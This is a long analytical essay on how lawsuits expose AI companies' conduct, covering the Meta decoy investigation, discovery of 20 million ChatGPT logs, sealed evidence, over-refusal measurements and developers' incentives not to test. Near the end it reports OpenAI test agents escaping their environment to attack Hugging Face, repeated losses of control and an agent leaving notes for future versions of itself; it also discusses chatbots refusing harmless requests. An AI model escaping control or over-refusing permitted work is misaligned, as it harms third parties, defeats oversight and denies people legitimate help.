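Investigators can also test a product by posing as its users. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, did this before suing Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. His office set up decoy accounts in the names of children aged 14 and under. The accounts received sexually explicit images and posts even when the supposed children had shown no interest in them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*. Torrez told WBUR (2026) that the investigation led to the arrest of three people who thought they were meeting a child.

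A passive decoy account can show more about how often harmful content appears than a prompt designed to elicit it. Suppose explicit images reached only one child's account in 10,000. An investigator with ten decoys would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing any. If several of the ten received such images, the true rate must be far higher. This inference holds only if the decoys behaved like ordinary children and the investigator reports every account, including those that received no such images.

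The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trial against Meta in New Mexico focuses on dangers* reports that a Meta spokesperson called the investigation "ethically compromised", citing its use of children's photographs, delays in reporting abuse material and the disposal of data from the investigators' devices. Meta's lawyers also accused the state of using hacked or stolen accounts. Torrez told CNN (2026) that these criticisms were a "distraction".

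The missing device data is the most serious of these complaints for reliability, because without it Meta may be unable to check what the decoys clicked on or how many decoys there were. The use of real children's photographs may have been wrong, but it does not change what Meta's systems sent to the accounts.

A week before the verdict, Hughes (2026) reported in *Meta defense in New Mexico trial rebuts 'marketplace for predators' allegation* that Meta had persuaded the judge to exclude most of the information about the state's civil investigation into child sexual abuse material. On March 24, 2026, the jury still found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total.

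The 75,000 is the jury's estimate of how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms without being properly told of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. It is not a count of explicit images or decoy accounts. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes the instruction to the jurors. For comparison, Instagram had an average of about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024.

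In August, after a second trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to address the harm to young people's mental health and safety. His findings on sexual exploitation draw on Meta's own documents and on witnesses, not on the decoys. In an internal test from 2019, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In 2020, a Meta employee wrote that one recommendation feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. Decoys alone cannot supply rates like these, and the state could obtain them only because it had sued.

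Meta said it would appeal both the verdict (KANW, *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M*, 2026) and the August ruling (Education Week, 2026).

Biedscheid's ruling also covers Meta's AI chatbots and bears on OpenAI's complaint about deceptive prompts. Meta had argued at length that teenagers work hard to get around its safety tools. Yet when the evidence concerned chatbots, he wrote, the company showed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using them as instructed. He found that some users could be "reasonably expected" to misuse chatbots maliciously or mischievously, in ways that hurt themselves or others. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using them to simulate such exchanges with a minor.

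On that view, a developer cannot dismiss a harmful output just because the prompt broke its terms of use. But the judge was deciding how to prevent future harm to children, and a copyright court might still ask whether the user or the company was responsible for a copy.

### The attempts that defendants do not see

The trial revealed Getty's failed prompts. In the United States, plaintiffs' lawyers can often keep their failed prompts private because courts have treated them as work product.

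The leading ruling came in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by authors who believed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books. They attached ChatGPT's summaries of the books to their complaint. OpenAI asked for the rest of their lawyers' tests, including negative results. In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to hand them over, reasoning that they could not use the helpful outputs and hide the others.

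The district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, reversed that part of the order in August. She reasoned that the prompts revealed how the lawyers who wrote them were thinking about the case, and that the law protects lawyers' thinking more strongly than the facts they collect. The authors had to disclose the prompts and account settings behind the outputs in their complaint, but not their other tests. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, a magistrate judge in the same federal district likewise protected tests that the publishers had not relied on.

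This protection makes sense because a list of failed prompts shows which theories a lawyer tried and gave up, and the other side could exploit it. If lawyers had to give defendants every failed prompt, they would also have a reason to test less before suing, and more of them might file on a hunch.

A complaint can give a badly misleading picture of how a model behaves. One that quotes 20 harmful outputs would read the same whether the lawyers made 40 attempts (a success rate of one in two) or 200,000 (one in 10,000).

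Developers can recover some of the missing information by running the disclosed prompts again. If one of them gives the harmful output 300 times in 1,000, its success rate is about 30%, however many other prompts failed. But rerunning the prompts does not reveal how many the lawyers tried before finding one that worked, which would be a clue to how unusual it is. Rerunning them also requires the same model version and settings, and the developer may have since changed or withdrawn that version. A developer may be able to find the failed attempts in its logs if it knows which accounts the lawyers used and has kept the records.

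Lawyers find it harder to shield tests from disclosure when their expert witnesses run them. Under the federal rules, an expert who gives a written report must disclose the facts and data considered in forming an opinion, which would normally include failed tests. To avoid this, a law firm can do the early testing itself, or pay a consultant who will never testify to do it, and then give the witness only the prompts that worked.

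Getty's 2,600 failed attempts helped Stability defeat the trade mark claim over its two newest models. If a law firm in California had made the same attempts before it chose an expert, it could probably have kept them from the defendant, and the court might not have learned of them.

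## What lawsuits reveal about AI companies and what stays sealed

An outside tester sees only a model's replies to the tester's own prompts. A plaintiff whose suit reaches discovery can ask for logs of the model's replies to other users, the results of the company's internal tests, and employees' messages about those tests. The plaintiff can also question those employees under oath.

In April 2025, a judicial panel sent a dozen copyright suits against OpenAI, including the New York Times's, to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides have asked him to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is lawful. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence.

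### The order for 20 million conversations

In May 2024 the news publishers asked OpenAI for ChatGPT conversations related to their articles. OpenAI replied that it could not easily search for them. It compresses old conversations for storage and would have to decompress billions of them to find every mention of the New York Times, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an objection to Wang's later orders. The two sides therefore agreed to decompress a sample and use it to draw conclusions about the rest.

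The publishers and OpenAI bargained for months over the number of conversations. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion, OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked Wang for 120 million before accepting 20 million as a first step. In August 2025 the publishers picked the conversations from a list OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then began removing names, contact details and identifying numbers.

In October the two sides disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers would see. OpenAI wanted to search it for text that matched the articles and hand over only the relevant conversations. The publishers estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 of its 20 million conversations. OpenAI argued that removing names would not protect the other users, because a conversation about somebody's finances or immigration status is private even without a name. It also complained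 that the court had shielded the Times's own chatbot records from disclosure. The publishers dismissed the privacy concern as a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein found that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy, given the limited sample, the removal of identities, and a protective order restricting what the parties may do with confidential material. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company's access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data.

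OpenAI's proposal would have let the publishers calculate how often ChatGPT copied articles, since that requires only the number of matches and the sample size. But they would have had to trust OpenAI's search. With the full sample, their experts can run their own searches and look for near-copies that OpenAI's method might miss. This also gives the experts access to ChatGPT users' conversations, and the users had no say in it.

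### How often ChatGPT copied articles

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. If the sample was effectively random, the true rate across all stored conversations is probably between 0.8 and 1.8 per million. Prompts written for a lawsuit can't be used to estimate this rate, because they don't show how often real users type anything similar.

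Measuring an event this rare takes a huge sample. A sample of 100,000 conversations would most likely have contained no copies. The 120 million conversations the publishers wanted would have cut the margin of error from about 40% of the estimate to about 16%.

OpenAI says the publishers' experts found between 0.02 and 1.1 copies in a million, and that the longest passages were 29 and 43 words. For the authors' books, OpenAI puts the rate at no more than 0.7 in a million, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026). The experts also tested the models directly, and the table compares those results, as OpenAI describes them, with those from the logs.

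| Evidence | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (OpenAI's expert) | 20 million | 24 copied passages |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles (OpenAI's expert) | More than 68,000 outputs | No copied passages |
| Adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles (OpenAI's expert) | More than 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of an article's text |
| Adversarial prompts (publishers' experts) | More than 250 million prompts, some to models the public cannot use | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles |

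The second row is weaker evidence than the first, although it looks like the best result for OpenAI. Finding nothing in 68,000 outputs is consistent with a true rate as high as 44 in a million, far above the rate in the logs.

The rate also depends on which conversations one counts. If only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million involved the publishers' articles, 24 copies would be 2% to 12% of those. Copying could be extremely rare across all ChatGPT users but fairly common among the few who asked about these articles. The count also leaves out close summaries, which the publishers object to as well.

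The publishers dispute the sample. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI let more than a million of the chosen conversations be deleted and substituted others. They say it replaced another 731,402 after a processing error. They argue that these changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles online. They also object to the redactions. OpenAI's first version, in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI delivered a cleaner version a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but it still masked some of the publishers' names and web domains.

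The substitutions probably matter less than the publishers suggest. If two million conversations were missing and contained copies ten times as often as the rest, including them would roughly double the rate, to a little over two in a million. Earlier deletions are harder to allow for. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations after the Times sued, including ones that users had deleted or had chosen not to save. People using ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete their conversations or not save them, but nobody can check that now.

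### The 88 million older conversations

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the order also covered parts of OpenAI president Greg Brockman's journal.

These logs could help show whether the filter worked. If, for example, ChatGPT copied articles in 20 conversations per million before the filter and one per million afterwards, the filter may have stopped up to 95% of the copying. Changes to the model could also explain some of the fall. The comparison is valid only if the older logs are representative, and OpenAI told the court that they were not.

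The publishers pursued these logs by questioning Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified for the company in January 2026. Wang found him unprepared and ordered him to testify for another three and a half hours, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The publishers say his second round of testimony showed that by June 2023, OpenAI had assembled 78 million conversations with identities already removed. It had done this for Project Giraffe, its effort to stop ChatGPT from repeating training data. Yet the publishers allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it had no practical way to search its logs for their articles.

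OpenAI rejects this account. It accuses the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and says it has spent millions of dollars on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It has also told the publishers that they had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations since April 2025.

The publishers want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and to treat it as established that ChatGPT copied their work on a substantial scale. Courts can impose such a finding on a party that withholds evidence. Because the finding would be a penalty, a regulator should not treat it as a measure of how often ChatGPT copies articles.

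### Internal messages and safety decisions

Some of what OpenAI and Microsoft employees had written about the news business became public in September 2026. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had described publishers as facing an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive", according to *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports that a Microsoft director had called the use of news articles "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions".

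Such messages, which no one could have obtained by prompting a model, are good evidence of what employees believed but weaker evidence that publishers lost readers. An economist hired by OpenAI compared individual users' browsing and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. The public cannot fully weigh the messages against this finding, because OpenAI's brief quotes the publishers' own expert on what happened to the Times's traffic, but the answer is blacked out.

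Most claims about internal safety decisions in the injury suits against AI developers are still allegations. If the Tumbler Ridge suits reach discovery, the families can ask for the messages about OpenAI's decision not to report the shooter and question the people involved. For now, the public has only two conflicting accounts.

New Mexico's case against Meta got further, although a state brought it and the main evidence concerned social networks. The decoy accounts showed a danger to children. The judge's findings also cited Meta's internal test of Instagram's recommendations, which showed that the company had known about the danger since 2019, four years before the state sued. That changed the question from whether the danger existed to why Meta had not done more about it.

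### What keeps evidence from the public

Few documents appear in a judge's published findings. Companies hand over most of their records under a protective order, which lets the plaintiff's lawyers and experts read them but not publish them. The public may see a document if a party files it in court, but parties often file it under seal.

In the OpenAI cases, even the main legal arguments are partly secret. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) notes that the publishers filed a redacted brief for the public and a full version under seal. OpenAI filed its response to the authors the same day, largely under seal. Monaco's testimony is also mostly redacted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so outsiders cannot read what Project Giraffe found.

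Journalists can challenge this secrecy. In September 2026, Bloomberg Industry Group asked the court to unseal the Times's latest proposed complaint and its exhibits. The publishers did not object, but Microsoft did, according to PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026). Some secrecy is justified because the records contain users' conversations and trade secrets. But a safety filter's failure rate is useful to customers and regulators, and publishing it need not reveal how the filter works.

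Settlements can keep evidence secret permanently. Character.AI and Google settled Megan Garcia's case, so her lawyers had no trial at which to present what they had found. A company may pay extra for secrecy, and a grieving family has little financial reason to refuse. Class actions are more open because a judge has to approve the settlement, which is why the terms of Anthropic's $1.5 billion deal with authors are public.

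Many customers never reach discovery in court because they have agreed to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead. Companies put arbitration clauses in their terms of use, usually with a ban on class actions, and OpenAI's consumer terms have included both. Arbitration has no public docket, and arbitrators generally allow less discovery than judges do. Authors, publishers and state governments have typically not agreed to arbitrate, which may be one reason their suits have produced the largest disclosures so far.

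Judges dismiss other cases before discovery. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet accused OpenAI of stripping copyright information from their articles. A judge dismissed their claims in November 2024 because the sites had not shown a concrete injury. The Intercept's suit survived, so its expert was able to search the 20 million conversations.

### Who else gets to use the findings

Combining the New York cases let more plaintiffs use the same evidence. Wang ordered OpenAI to give the authors the same 20 million conversations it had to give the publishers, even though the authors had not filed their own motion. OpenAI had to unpack and clean the logs only once. A small publication such as The Intercept could hardly have paid for the dispute over the logs on its own.

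The drawback is that all the plaintiffs depend on one sample. If the deletions skewed it, they all share the same error, whereas separate red teams might have made different mistakes. Coordination can also cause delay, as it did in the Raines' case.

Evidence can also pass between unrelated suits. The copyright plaintiffs asked for Brockman's journal after it came to light in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. They also obtained the sworn testimony that Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave in that case. When OpenAI held back the accompanying exhibits, Wang threatened to fine it $100 a day. Musk lost because he sued too late, so even a failed suit can produce evidence for other plaintiffs.

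Regulators and other developers have less access. Protective orders commonly limit the use of documents to the case at hand, so the publishers' lawyers could not simply send the Project Giraffe results to a state attorney general. The attorney general could subpoena the results, but would first have to know they existed, and might learn that only from a public filing. A rival developer would learn from OpenAI's brief that the publishers' experts had used 250 million prompts, but to prevent the same fault in its own model, it would need to know which kinds of prompt worked.

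## How developers change their products and records in response

A company that considers only its liability will pay for a safety measure if the measure saves more in expected damages than it costs. Suppose long chatbot conversations do $100 million of harm a year to children, and the developer pays 50 cents for each dollar of that harm. Careless medical answers do $400 million of harm, but the victims rarely sue, so the developer pays one cent per dollar. For $4 million, the developer could cut either harm by a tenth. Making the conversations safer would prevent $10 million of harm and save the developer $5 million, so it would fund that project. It would turn down the medical project, which would prevent $40 million of harm but save the developer only $400,000.

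If a developer paid 50 cents in damages for every dollar of harm, whatever the kind of harm, it would still spend too little on safety, but it would choose the right safety projects. Expected liability leads a developer to focus on the worst harms only if lawsuits cover harms in proportion to their size, which AI lawsuits so far do not.

### Why effort moves to what lawyers can find

Holmström and Milgrom studied the same problem inside companies in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides limited attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. For example, if a school pays a teacher for raising test scores, the teacher works harder on them and may neglect students' curiosity, even if the teacher was happy to encourage it before.

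If the worker does not mind risk, the best reward for an extra hour on the measured task is

reward = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured one, and k is how much time the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured one gains. Suppose an hour spent on faults that lawyers can find is worth $300 to the public, an hour spent on hidden faults is worth $200, and k is one half. The best reward is then $200. If an hour on hidden faults were worth $400 and k were one, the formula would give a negative number, and it would be better not to reward work on the faults lawyers can find.

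No court sets damages this way. A jury compensates the plaintiff without considering what other work the developer's engineers might have done. Liability for visible faults could therefore be too strong even when it equals the harm those faults cause.

How serious this is for AI depends mostly on k. Some safety work reduces both visible and hidden faults. In that case k is negative, and lawsuits over visible faults make hidden ones rarer too. For example, a system built to notice suicidal users may also notice delusional ones, and better monitoring helps with almost everything. But a list of forbidden phrases doesn't help with anything that isn't on the list.

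### Blocked prompts, filters and names

Stability AI made about the narrowest change possible during its dispute with Getty Images. It blocked the prompts that Getty had cited as producing copies of its photographs. Getty then dropped its claim over those outputs. Wiggin (2025), a law firm, quotes the judge's explanation that the relief Getty could have won "has now been substantially achieved". (Getty dropped its claim over training for a different reason, a lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain.)

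Stability blocked the prompts at issue, which gave Getty what it had asked for on them without a ruling. But a photographer whose pictures appear in response to other prompts would have to bring a separate claim, and blocking a prompt does not change the model. Stability repaired its newer models by removing watermarked pictures from their training data, but the messages quoted at trial do not show how much Getty's suit influenced that decision.

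OpenAI's filter against reproducing protected text targets a type of output instead of a list of prompts, so it can help publishers who never sued. It doesn't address close summaries or how OpenAI obtained the articles. According to the publishers themselves, OpenAI was already working on the problem by June 2023, six months before the New York Times sued. The suit therefore came too late to have started the work, though the prospect of one may have influenced it.

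Defamation complaints produced a cruder response. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor who had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual-harassment accusation against him. Not every blocked name had a known complaint behind it. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and restored the name.

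A block of this kind removes nearly all the risk of another false statement about Brian Hood, but it also removes every true statement about him, including that he was the whistleblower. It affects anyone else with the same name too. A teacher with a student called Brian Hood could not use ChatGPT to sort the class register. The block did not fix ChatGPT's tendency to invent crimes, so the next person it falsely accused would also have to complain. Because a defamation claim can only be brought by the person named, a developer can address it by blocking that person's name, which takes very little effort.

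Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or that the product was defective. Without such a rule, a company might leave a dangerous product unrepaired for fear that fixing it would be treated as an admission of fault. California's protection is weaker because its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule does not cover strict liability claims. The injury suits against OpenAI in San Francisco include strict product liability claims, so the families may be able to use the company's later safety features as evidence against it.

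### Changes for minors

The two companies with the most lawsuits over chatbot injuries have both made much broader changes for young users. The table lists these changes alongside events at the time.

| When | Legal and political events | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention pop-ups and a reminder after an hour of use |
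| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August and September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI; the FTC opens an inquiry into companion chatbots; bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI launches parental controls and announces that it will estimate users' ages |
| October and November 2025 | California enacts SB 243; senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
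| January 2026 | More families have sued OpenAI | OpenAI starts estimating ages in ChatGPT |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with the states over children's safety | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

Character.AI announced its first set of changes in the same week that Garcia sued, and OpenAI published its plans for parental controls on the day the Raines sued. Both companies must have been working on some of this already, because such features take more than a day to build, but the lawsuits probably affected when they announced the changes and may have affected how quickly they finished them.

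The cause of Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, the most drastic change in the table, is harder to establish. When the company announced the ban, it faced several suits, a federal inquiry, a new state law and a bill that would have required something similar. The suits had helped bring about the other pressures, since Garcia campaigned for legislation and testified to the Senate. A lawsuit can therefore change a product through politics even if it never reaches trial, and a study of only verdicts and settlements would miss this effect.

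Companies have also made such changes without a lawsuit over a chatbot death. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal Meta guidelines had allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta withdrew that part of the guidelines and said within weeks that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. This suggests that bad publicity can be enough to prompt changes, although Meta was already defending New Mexico's suit over children's safety on its social networks.

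*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* lists parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate versions of the model among the protections OpenAI named in its defence that October. OpenAI had added the reminders in early August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued. The protections did not prevent the states' suits. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) also reports that OpenAI promised to keep improving the protections.

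Age limits don't protect adults, who brought or were the subject of six of the seven suits filed on November 6, 2025. OpenAI also made some changes for all users. In October 2025 it reported that, by its own measure, an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive mental-health conversations. It later withdrew GPT-4o, the model at issue in the first eight suits, but said it did so because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

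Estimating ages creates its own problems. If 100 of 1,000 users are minors, a system that recognises 90% of minors but mistakes 5% of adults for minors would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, and miss ten minors. OpenAI has said that it will treat a user as under 18 when in doubt. Adults misjudged as minors must then prove their age or use the restricted version. The policy makes sense for safety, and also for liability, because the parents of a missed minor could sue for millions, while a misjudged adult could hardly sue over the inconvenience.

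### Whether lawsuits cause over-refusal

The same imbalance could make a model refuse too much. A developer may face a suit if its chatbot answers a dangerous question and somebody dies, but at worst loses a customer if the chatbot refuses a harmless question from a nurse or a novelist. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore accept many needless refusals to avoid one bad answer.

Measured rates of over-refusal depend heavily on the model and the prompts. XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts published by Röttger and colleagues in 2023, includes questions like how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 refused 0.07% of the harmless requests in its own test, down from 0.45% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 three months earlier. A rate of 0.07% would still mean 700,000 refusals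 in a billion harmless requests. The two tests aren't comparable, because XSTest consists of prompts chosen to look dangerous.

OR-Bench, a larger 2024 test with 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, found that models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. Over-refusal could therefore result from any effort to make a model safer, whether the motive was fear of lawsuits, fear of bad press or concern for users. None of these tests can separate those motives, so they do not show that liability causes over-refusal.

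The closest thing to direct evidence that lawsuits cause over-refusal comes from OpenAI. In September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued the company, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers even in creative writing. A 17-year-old who wanted help with a short story about a friend's death would presumably be refused. In October, Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health. He said this had made it less useful to many people without such problems, and that the company would now relax the limits for adults. The timing of the restrictions fits the theory, but Altman gave safety as the reason, and the company began loosening the rules while the suits were multiplying.

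A convincing study would need to compare two similar groups of users, only one of which could sue. Nobody has done this for chatbots, but economists have done it for hospitals.

### What defensive medicine suggests

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they act to protect themselves from patients' claims rather than to improve patients' health. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* distinguishes a "positive" form, in which the doctor orders extra tests or procedures, from a "negative" form, in which the doctor refuses to perform risky ones. Over-refusal by a chatbot resembles the negative form, while extra warnings, pop-ups and age checks resemble the positive form.

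Many doctors say they practise defensive medicine. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine* surveyed American neurosurgeons, and 72% said they ordered scans solely to protect themselves, 67% said the same of laboratory tests, and 66% of consultations with other doctors. These figures show how common the habit is but not how many extra tests and consultations it produces, because a surgeon who orders one unnecessary scan a year counts the same as one who orders a hundred. Surgeons who dislike malpractice suits also have a reason to blame unnecessary tests on the suits.

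Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a rule in American military law to measure how the right to sue affects spending on care. Active-duty members of the armed forces could not sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but could if a civilian hospital treated them. Their spouses and children could sue in either case. When a military hospital closed, both groups had to go to civilian hospitals, but only the active-duty patients gained the right to sue. The change in spending on the families' care therefore shows the effect of moving to a civilian hospital, and any further change among active-duty patients can be attributed to the right to sue.

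Patients who could not sue cost 5% less to treat in hospital, with no measurable harm to their health. Frakes and Gruber call this evidence suggestive. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they attribute much of the difference to fewer diagnostic tests and say the effect on American health spending is limited. Such a clean comparison is unusual. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* notes that there are few settings in which some patients can sue and similar patients cannot.

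Most other researchers have compared American states before and after they limited malpractice suits, and their results conflict, according to *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*. The paper cites an estimate that 3% to 4% of health costs are associated with defensive medicine. Later estimates are lower but still about $55 billion a year.

If AI developers were like hospitals, liability would probably have a modest effect, much smaller than the people at risk of being sued believe. But the comparison may not hold. Frakes and Gruber mainly measured positive defensive medicine, such as extra tests, because hospital spending records don't show which patients doctors turned away. American hospitals are also often paid for extra tests. A chatbot company earns nothing from a refusal and may lose the user to a competitor, so it has a commercial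 reason to limit refusals. On the other hand, one policy change at OpenAI affects hundreds of millions of people at once, while each doctor decides separately.

The finding about patients' health weakens the case for liability. If the threat of suits had made doctors much more careful in ways that mattered, patients who could not sue should have done worse. But licensing, inspections and professional training help hospitals keep standards up without lawsuits, and AI developers have much less of this. The threat of a suit may do more good where little else restrains a company.

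### When it is cheaper not to know

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits gives companies another reason not to look for dangers in their products, beyond the commercial risk that bad results could damage their reputation. A test result may help a plaintiff prove that the product caused an injury. It may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation.

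Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of having a hidden fault that would cost its developer $3 million in damages on average. A developer that doesn't test expects to pay $600,000. If testing would find the fault and a repair costs $1 million, the expected repair cost is $200,000. The benefits of testing therefore outweigh its costs as long as those costs are below $400,000.

But suppose the fault has no reliable repair, as is often the case with language models, and the developer would release the model anyway. A report in its files describing the fault could raise the expected damages from $3 million to $18 million. Testing would then increase the developer's expected liability from $600,000 to $3.6 million. The developer could avoid this by not releasing the model, but it would lose the profits.

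The calculation changes again if juries punish a failure to test. A developer that would also face $18 million in damages for skipping an obvious test saves nothing by staying ignorant, so it might as well run the test. Liability therefore discourages testing mainly for faults that the developer does not know how to fix and that nobody would expect it to look for. Unfortunately, the least understood risks of advanced AI, such as models that evade human control, largely fit that description. Ramakrishnan regards gathering evidence about such risks as perhaps the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and notes that society depends on developers to do much of it.

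Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators often require them to test. According to Ramakrishnan, holding AI developers strictly liable would not solve the problem, because evidence of bad conduct would still attract punitive damages. Strict liability could even make things worse. Victims of a cyberattack would struggle to trace it to an open-weight model, so a developer could reduce its liability by choosing that riskier form of release. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to worry that a jury would find that choice careless.

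Some evidence from other fields suggests that companies do limit what they write down. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on security breaches. They found that lawyers often run the investigation after a breach to keep the findings confidential, and tell the technical experts not to produce a written report or recommend improvements. The company is then harder to sue but may learn less about how the attackers got in.

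Meta is a possible example from the technology industry. New Mexico's case against the company would have been weaker if Meta had never run its 2019 test of Instagram's recommendations. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company's lawyers screening and sometimes blocking research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. If the employees are right, the lawyers were responding to leaks and investigations as well as lawsuits.

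Ramakrishnan points out that once a developer knows it has caused more damage than it can pay for, it has little left to lose and may rush out risky products in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### What OpenAI's disclosures cost it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models when hundreds of AI agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published an account of the incident. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states quoted that account in a letter to the company as grounds for saying it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. Six of those attorneys general were among the eight who sued in October, and Bernard and Hendrix report that those suits also cite OpenAI's admissions.

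OpenAI's description of its mistake became evidence against it, which seems to illustrate Ramakrishnan's argument. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret. Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the FBI, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. If OpenAI had stayed silent, it would have faced suits based on Hugging Face's technical report, and probably an accusation of a cover-up as well. The case shows that plaintiffs will use a disclosure, but it doesn't show that silence would have cost OpenAI less.

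California announced its suit on November 16. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* discloses OpenAI's admission to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Outsiders might never have learned of many of these incidents otherwise. The state put OpenAI's figure in the opening pages of the complaint, which calls the company a danger to the public. Any developer's lawyer who reads it may wonder whether the company should count such incidents at all.

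The rest of the complaint gives that lawyer reasons to count them. The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack, and of falsely assuring the public that it tested under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. But if they succeed, OpenAI will be held liable for poor monitoring and for withholding information, and a developer that had watched its agents closely and reported everything would be in a better position.

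Besides asking for information, the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI in their letter to "cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, until it could show that it can run them safely. These tests are a form of red teaming, which developers use to learn how dangerous a model could be before releasing it. But the demand was not unreasonable, because the attack on Hugging Face came out of such a test. The best response would be to build a test environment that agents cannot escape. Stopping the tests would cost less, but OpenAI would then know less about the models it releases.

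The letter also makes it harder for OpenAI to avoid liability by destroying records. It lists 11 kinds of records that the company must keep, including employees' complaints about safety and notes that one agent had apparently left for future versions of itself. A court can penalize a company for destroying such records once a suit is likely. A company can still decide not to create records in the future, which is much harder for a court to punish.

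### Why ignorance may be a bad defence

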